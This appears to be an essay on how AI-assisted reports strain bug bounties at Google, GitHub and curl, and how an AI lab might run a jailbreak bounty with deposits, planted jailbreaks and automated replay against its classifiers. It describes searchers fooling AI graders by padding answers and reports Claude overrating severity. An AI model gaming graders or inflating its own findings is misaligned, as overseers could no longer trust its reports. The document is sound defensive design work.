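On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, such as the Go programming language. It still accepts reports of problems in how the software is built and distributed, such as leaked passwords for publishing it. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that most of these were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

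Google had first tried two milder measures, but neither was enough. In March its engineers complained that some AI-written reports invented ways to trigger a flaw, and that others described real coding errors that did no harm where they occurred (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) describes both measures. Google began to require that reports of memory errors in its most important projects include either a reproduction in an existing testing tool or a repair that the project had already accepted. In April it stopped paying for product flaws in less important projects.

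GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, kept its bounty open to the public but cut its public payouts. GitHub (2026) announced that from 27 July the public programme would pay $10,000 for a critical flaw, while an invited group would get $30,000 or more. The public rate had been $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A searcher can earn a place in the invited group with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium or seven low.

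GitHub also adopted HackerOne's "signal" requirement, which uses a score based on how a person's past reports turned out. People below the required score can send only a limited number of reports, and newcomers can send up to four. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, had already stopped taking new reports. SecurityWeek attributed that pause to an influx of AI-assisted research.

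The curl project went furthest, abolishing its rewards at the end of January 2026. In September 2025 its security team of seven was getting three or four reports a week, and assessing one could take from hours to several days, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025). The number of reports fell sharply after the rewards ended. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, acknowledged that the move might explain part of the drop. In March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

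The reports returned anyway, with about ten arriving each day in one week of October 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Ending the rewards had removed one reason to send bad reports, but people with capable AI tools kept looking for flaws in curl without being paid.

Since 26 October curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities below high severity in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says this covers more than 90% of recent submissions. Stenberg does not expect the policy to reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share that work. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. An AI lab could not safely copy this policy, because a jailbreak that does little harm on its own model may do more harm on another company's.

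### Valid reports that outrun checking and repair

Most of the reports curl received were right when it changed its rules, unlike the mostly wrong ones that led Google to close its programme. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that the AI-assisted reports curl now receives are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring them would betray curl's users. In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) notes that better reports take longer to handle, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

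Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude models to find flaws in important software, has produced valid reports far faster than anyone can deal with them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By early November the project had made 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger. Removing duplicates and withdrawn findings left 5,276:

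- 217 had the status "fixed".
- 4,866 were with the maintainers, the people who look after each program, but not marked as fixed.
- 193 had not yet gone to the maintainers.

The count probably understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings as patched, whether or not the maintainers had replied to Anthropic. That is still only about 12% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic says it has reported. Maintainers had had little time to deal with many of these findings, because the ledger had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in two months, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

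Some of the unrepaired findings will turn out not to be security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. On 5 November curl received 45 reports in a single email, most of them rated low in severity (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Each included a reproduction, and many included a suggested repair. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted soon afterwards, curl had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and left nine undecided.

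Assessment is the main bottleneck for curl. According to Stenberg's slides, the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. But complex flaws can be harder to repair. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models of mid-2026 write repairs for six complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved.

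Jailbreaks may be more like the complex flaws, since repairing one can mean retraining a classifier. If a lab already has ten universal jailbreaks that it can't repair this month, an eleventh is worth less to it, so it should use a lower value of w in the budget test. The lab may even be right to close the bounty for a while. Leaving it open also produces more duplicates, because searchers keep finding jailbreaks that the lab has known about for weeks. Duplicates in the Glasswing ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which Garrity attributes to findings sitting unreported while other people discovered the same flaws.

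### When a junk report pays

Suppose somebody uses an AI model to write a report about a jailbreak that doesn't work. Writing it costs k, and the lab pays out the prize V by mistake with probability p. The sender gains pV − k on average. With a prize of $50,000, a 0.1% chance of a mistake and a writing cost of $1, the average gain is $50 − $1 = $49.

A thousand such reports would cost their sender $1,000 and the lab $200,000 to check. There is a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, so the sender would collect about $31,600 on average, even if the lab can pay the prize only once. To make junk reports unprofitable through better checking alone, the lab would have to wrongly accept only one in 50,000 of them.

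A deposit is easier. If senders put down a deposit D and get it back only when the lab accepts the report, junk reports stop being profitable once (1 − p)D = pV − k, which here gives D = $49.05. The deposit has to grow with the prize, so the $512,000 bounty from the original example would need a deposit of about $512.

Shifting prize money to a planted jailbreak reduces the problem. A computer can check whether a report releases the planted jailbreak's marker, so a false claim has almost no chance of winning. If the lab puts $25,000 on the planted jailbreak and $25,000 on a new one, a junk report can realistically win only the second prize. The gain from submitting a junk report falls to $24, and so does the necessary deposit.

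Deposits don't deter people who believe their mistaken reports. Someone whose AI model has convinced them they have a 5% chance of winning $50,000 would pay a deposit of up to about $2,600. Stenberg calls such people "sloptimists". They probably send many of the bad reports that bounties receive, and a $49 deposit would stop few of them.

But it might persuade some of them to check their work. In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), the computer scientists Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags model searchers who decide how much effort to put into validating a finding before they report it. Searchers validate too little because they do the work, while much of the benefit goes to the organisation, which has fewer bad reports to read.

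A deposit that is forfeited when a report is wrong makes searchers share the cost of bad reports. Suppose 95% of a searcher's unchecked reports are wrong, and testing a report to find out costs $20. Without a deposit, the searcher has no financial reason to run the test. With a $49 deposit, the searcher loses an average of $46.55 on each untested report, so the test is worth running.

Laszka and colleagues analyse two rules that platforms already used, a minimum accuracy and a limit on how often people may report. Both rules hold every searcher to the same standard, although some find it much easier than others to validate their reports. Laszka and colleagues propose rewarding validation instead, which lets each searcher choose how much to do. A deposit similarly lets searchers decide whether to risk money on a promising idea they are unsure about.

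The lab should not keep forfeited deposits. If it did, it would earn $49 every time it rejected a report, and searchers who already suspect companies of looking for excuses not to pay would have another reason to stay away. The platform could hold the deposits and give forfeited ones to charity.

### Using the planted jailbreak to sort the queue

A planted jailbreak might help with triage by showing which searchers are competent. The lab could announce that it will read a searcher's other reports first if they find the planted jailbreak.

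Suppose 1,000 people submit reports and 5% of them are serious. If 90% of the serious people and 10% of the others find the planted jailbreak, the finders are 45 serious people and 95 others, so 32% of finders are serious. If staff read the finders' reports first, they reach 90% of the serious people after reading 14% of the queue.

If AI tools let 80% of the others find it too, there are 805 finders, of whom 45 are serious. The probability that a finder is serious drops to 5.6%, barely above the 5% for all submitters.

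| | Others rarely find it (10%) | Others usually find it (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious finders | 45 | 45 |
| Other finders | 95 | 760 |
| Chance that a finder is serious | 32% | 5.6% |
| Share of the queue that staff read first | 14% | 80.5% |

The planted jailbreak also attracts some of the people it is supposed to sort. Suppose that without it, 200 people would each submit two reports, and each report costs $200 to triage, for a total of $80,000. Planting the jailbreak raises the number of people to 1,000. Checking their claims to the planted prize automatically might cost $1 each, but reading the two other reports each person submits would cost $400,000. Reading only the finders' reports would cost $56,000, less than the original bill, if few of the 800 newcomers find the planted jailbreak, but $322,000, about four times the original bill, if most of them do.

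A leaked answer would be worse, because once the trigger appears in a public forum, anybody can submit it, and a submission no longer shows that the sender found it independently. A lab that plants the jailbreak as an exception in a filter's code could give each account its own exception and marker. A leaked trigger would then work for only one account, and the marker would show which one. The versions would have to be about equally hard to find, and the lab could check this only by testing more of them.

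Staff should first read reports from people who found the planted jailbreak, without discarding the rest. Someone who attacks the model in an original way may miss it because they never tried the usual disguises, and may also be the most likely to find something the lab has overlooked. In the example, five serious people are among the 860 who didn't find it. Staff could read a random sample of reports from that group each week.

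### Replaying jailbreaks automatically

A lab can check most jailbreak reports with less effort than a software team needs to check bug reports. To test a bug report, someone may have to build the right version of the program with the right settings and then work out whether anybody uses it that way. Stenberg describes AI models finding strange behaviour in curl by combining its options in sequences nobody is likely to use. The behaviour is real, but deciding whether it matters takes someone who knows the program and its users.

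With a universal jailbreak, the lab fixed the target and the questions before the bounty opened. A typical report contains a prompt that the searcher says gets answers to all of them, so a script can test the claim:

1. It sends the prompt to a fresh copy of the model with each forbidden question, say 20 times per question.
2. It records how often the classifiers block the exchange and how often the model refuses.
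3. It passes the remaining answers to an AI grader, which compares them with the lab's rubric.
4. It forwards the report to staff if enough of the answers pass.

The script does not use the searcher's transcript, so it would catch reports like those about Claude Fable 5 in which some examples had not come from that model. It makes 200 runs for ten questions, so at five cents per run, each report costs $10 to test. If 5% of the 2,480 reports in the first example pass, the lab spends $24,800 on replay and another $24,800 on staff time for the 124 that pass. The total is $49,600, a tenth of the original bill.

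Some real jailbreaks would fail such a test. An attacker may have to adjust each message to the model's previous reply, which a fixed script can't do. The searcher could submit a program that carries on the conversation, but then staff would have to run a stranger's code safely. The lab may also have updated its classifiers since the searcher's attempt, so it should keep a copy of each version used during the bounty.

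An AI grader can make mistakes in the searcher's favour. Searchers in Anthropic's first round gained points for long answers, and a searcher who controls the prompt can also tell the model to fill its answer with text that impresses graders. Models may overrate severity even when nobody is trying to fool them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A lab can let a grader reject the obvious failures, but people should approve every payment.

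Staff have to judge harm because an answer can satisfy a rubric and still be wrong or merely repeat a textbook. Only specialists can judge answers to biology questions, and there are few of them. Replay filters out the reports in which the model refused, but the specialists still have to read the long, plausible answers, which take the most time.

Checking whether a jailbreak is new is even harder to automate. An AI model can reword a single technique thousands of times in an afternoon, and if the lab pays for each new universal jailbreak, a searcher has an incentive to present 20 wordings as 20 discoveries. After fixing one jailbreak, the lab can rerun every report still in the queue. Those that no longer work probably exploit the same weakness. But a broad repair, such as a retrained classifier, may also block unrelated jailbreaks, and their finders could fairly complain if the lab called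 them duplicates. Staff should therefore examine the technique itself before they refuse to pay.

### Screening rules and whom they shut out

Every rule that reduces the number of reports also turns away some people the lab would have liked to hear from.

| Rule | Whom it shuts out | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | People who can't spare the money or easily send it | Reports by people who wrongly believe they will win |
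| Report limit | Searchers with many real findings | Junk from people with several accounts |
| Reputation | Newcomers | Careless reports from established searchers |
| Invitation | Anyone the lab hasn't chosen | AI-written reports from people it has chosen |
| Required reproduction | People who notice a weakness but can't complete the attack | Reproducible behaviour that does no harm |
| Automatic grading | People whose attacks a script can't replay | Answers designed to please the grader |

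Requiring a reproduction is probably the least harmful of these rules for a jailbreak bounty, because a working prompt is already a reproduction. For software, the rule means more work for the searcher. In its May 2026 post, GitHub welcomed AI tools but required a working demonstration of real harm, and said it would treat reports that only described what an attack could lead to as incomplete. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as similarly preferring, in its main programmes, concise reports that contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts". The rule has limits, since all 45 reports that curl received in November came with reproductions and curl still rejected most of those it had ruled on.

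Report limits are the simplest rule to introduce. If each of the 124 searchers could send only four reports, the triage bill would fall from $496,000 to $99,200. The lab could restore a searcher's allowance whenever a report proved valid, so that productive searchers never ran out. Limits require some identity check, because one person could otherwise open 30 accounts, but in an invited bounty the lab already knows who everyone is.

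Reputation and invitation are riskier because people who are good at finding jailbreaks don't always have a record in security. Examples include the lawyer who did best on the original Arena and the productive newcomers to Google's programme. GitHub allows four initial reports so that such people can still take part. A lab could also accept a record earned elsewhere, such as on the Arena's leaderboard.

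Deposits are best kept for people who have no track record and have used up their allowance of reports. A confident newcomer can then deposit $49 to continue, while everyone else can take part without paying. A lab could waive the deposit for people who can't afford it, but verifying their circumstances would also take staff time.

A lab that has planted a jailbreak for other reasons can also let newcomers with no record earn the right to submit some additional reports by finding it. This would require one automatic check. The lab should first have pilot testers try to find the jailbreak using only a popular AI model and a simple request. If most of them succeed, finding it is weak evidence of a newcomer's ability, and the lab should rely on the ordinary allowance instead.
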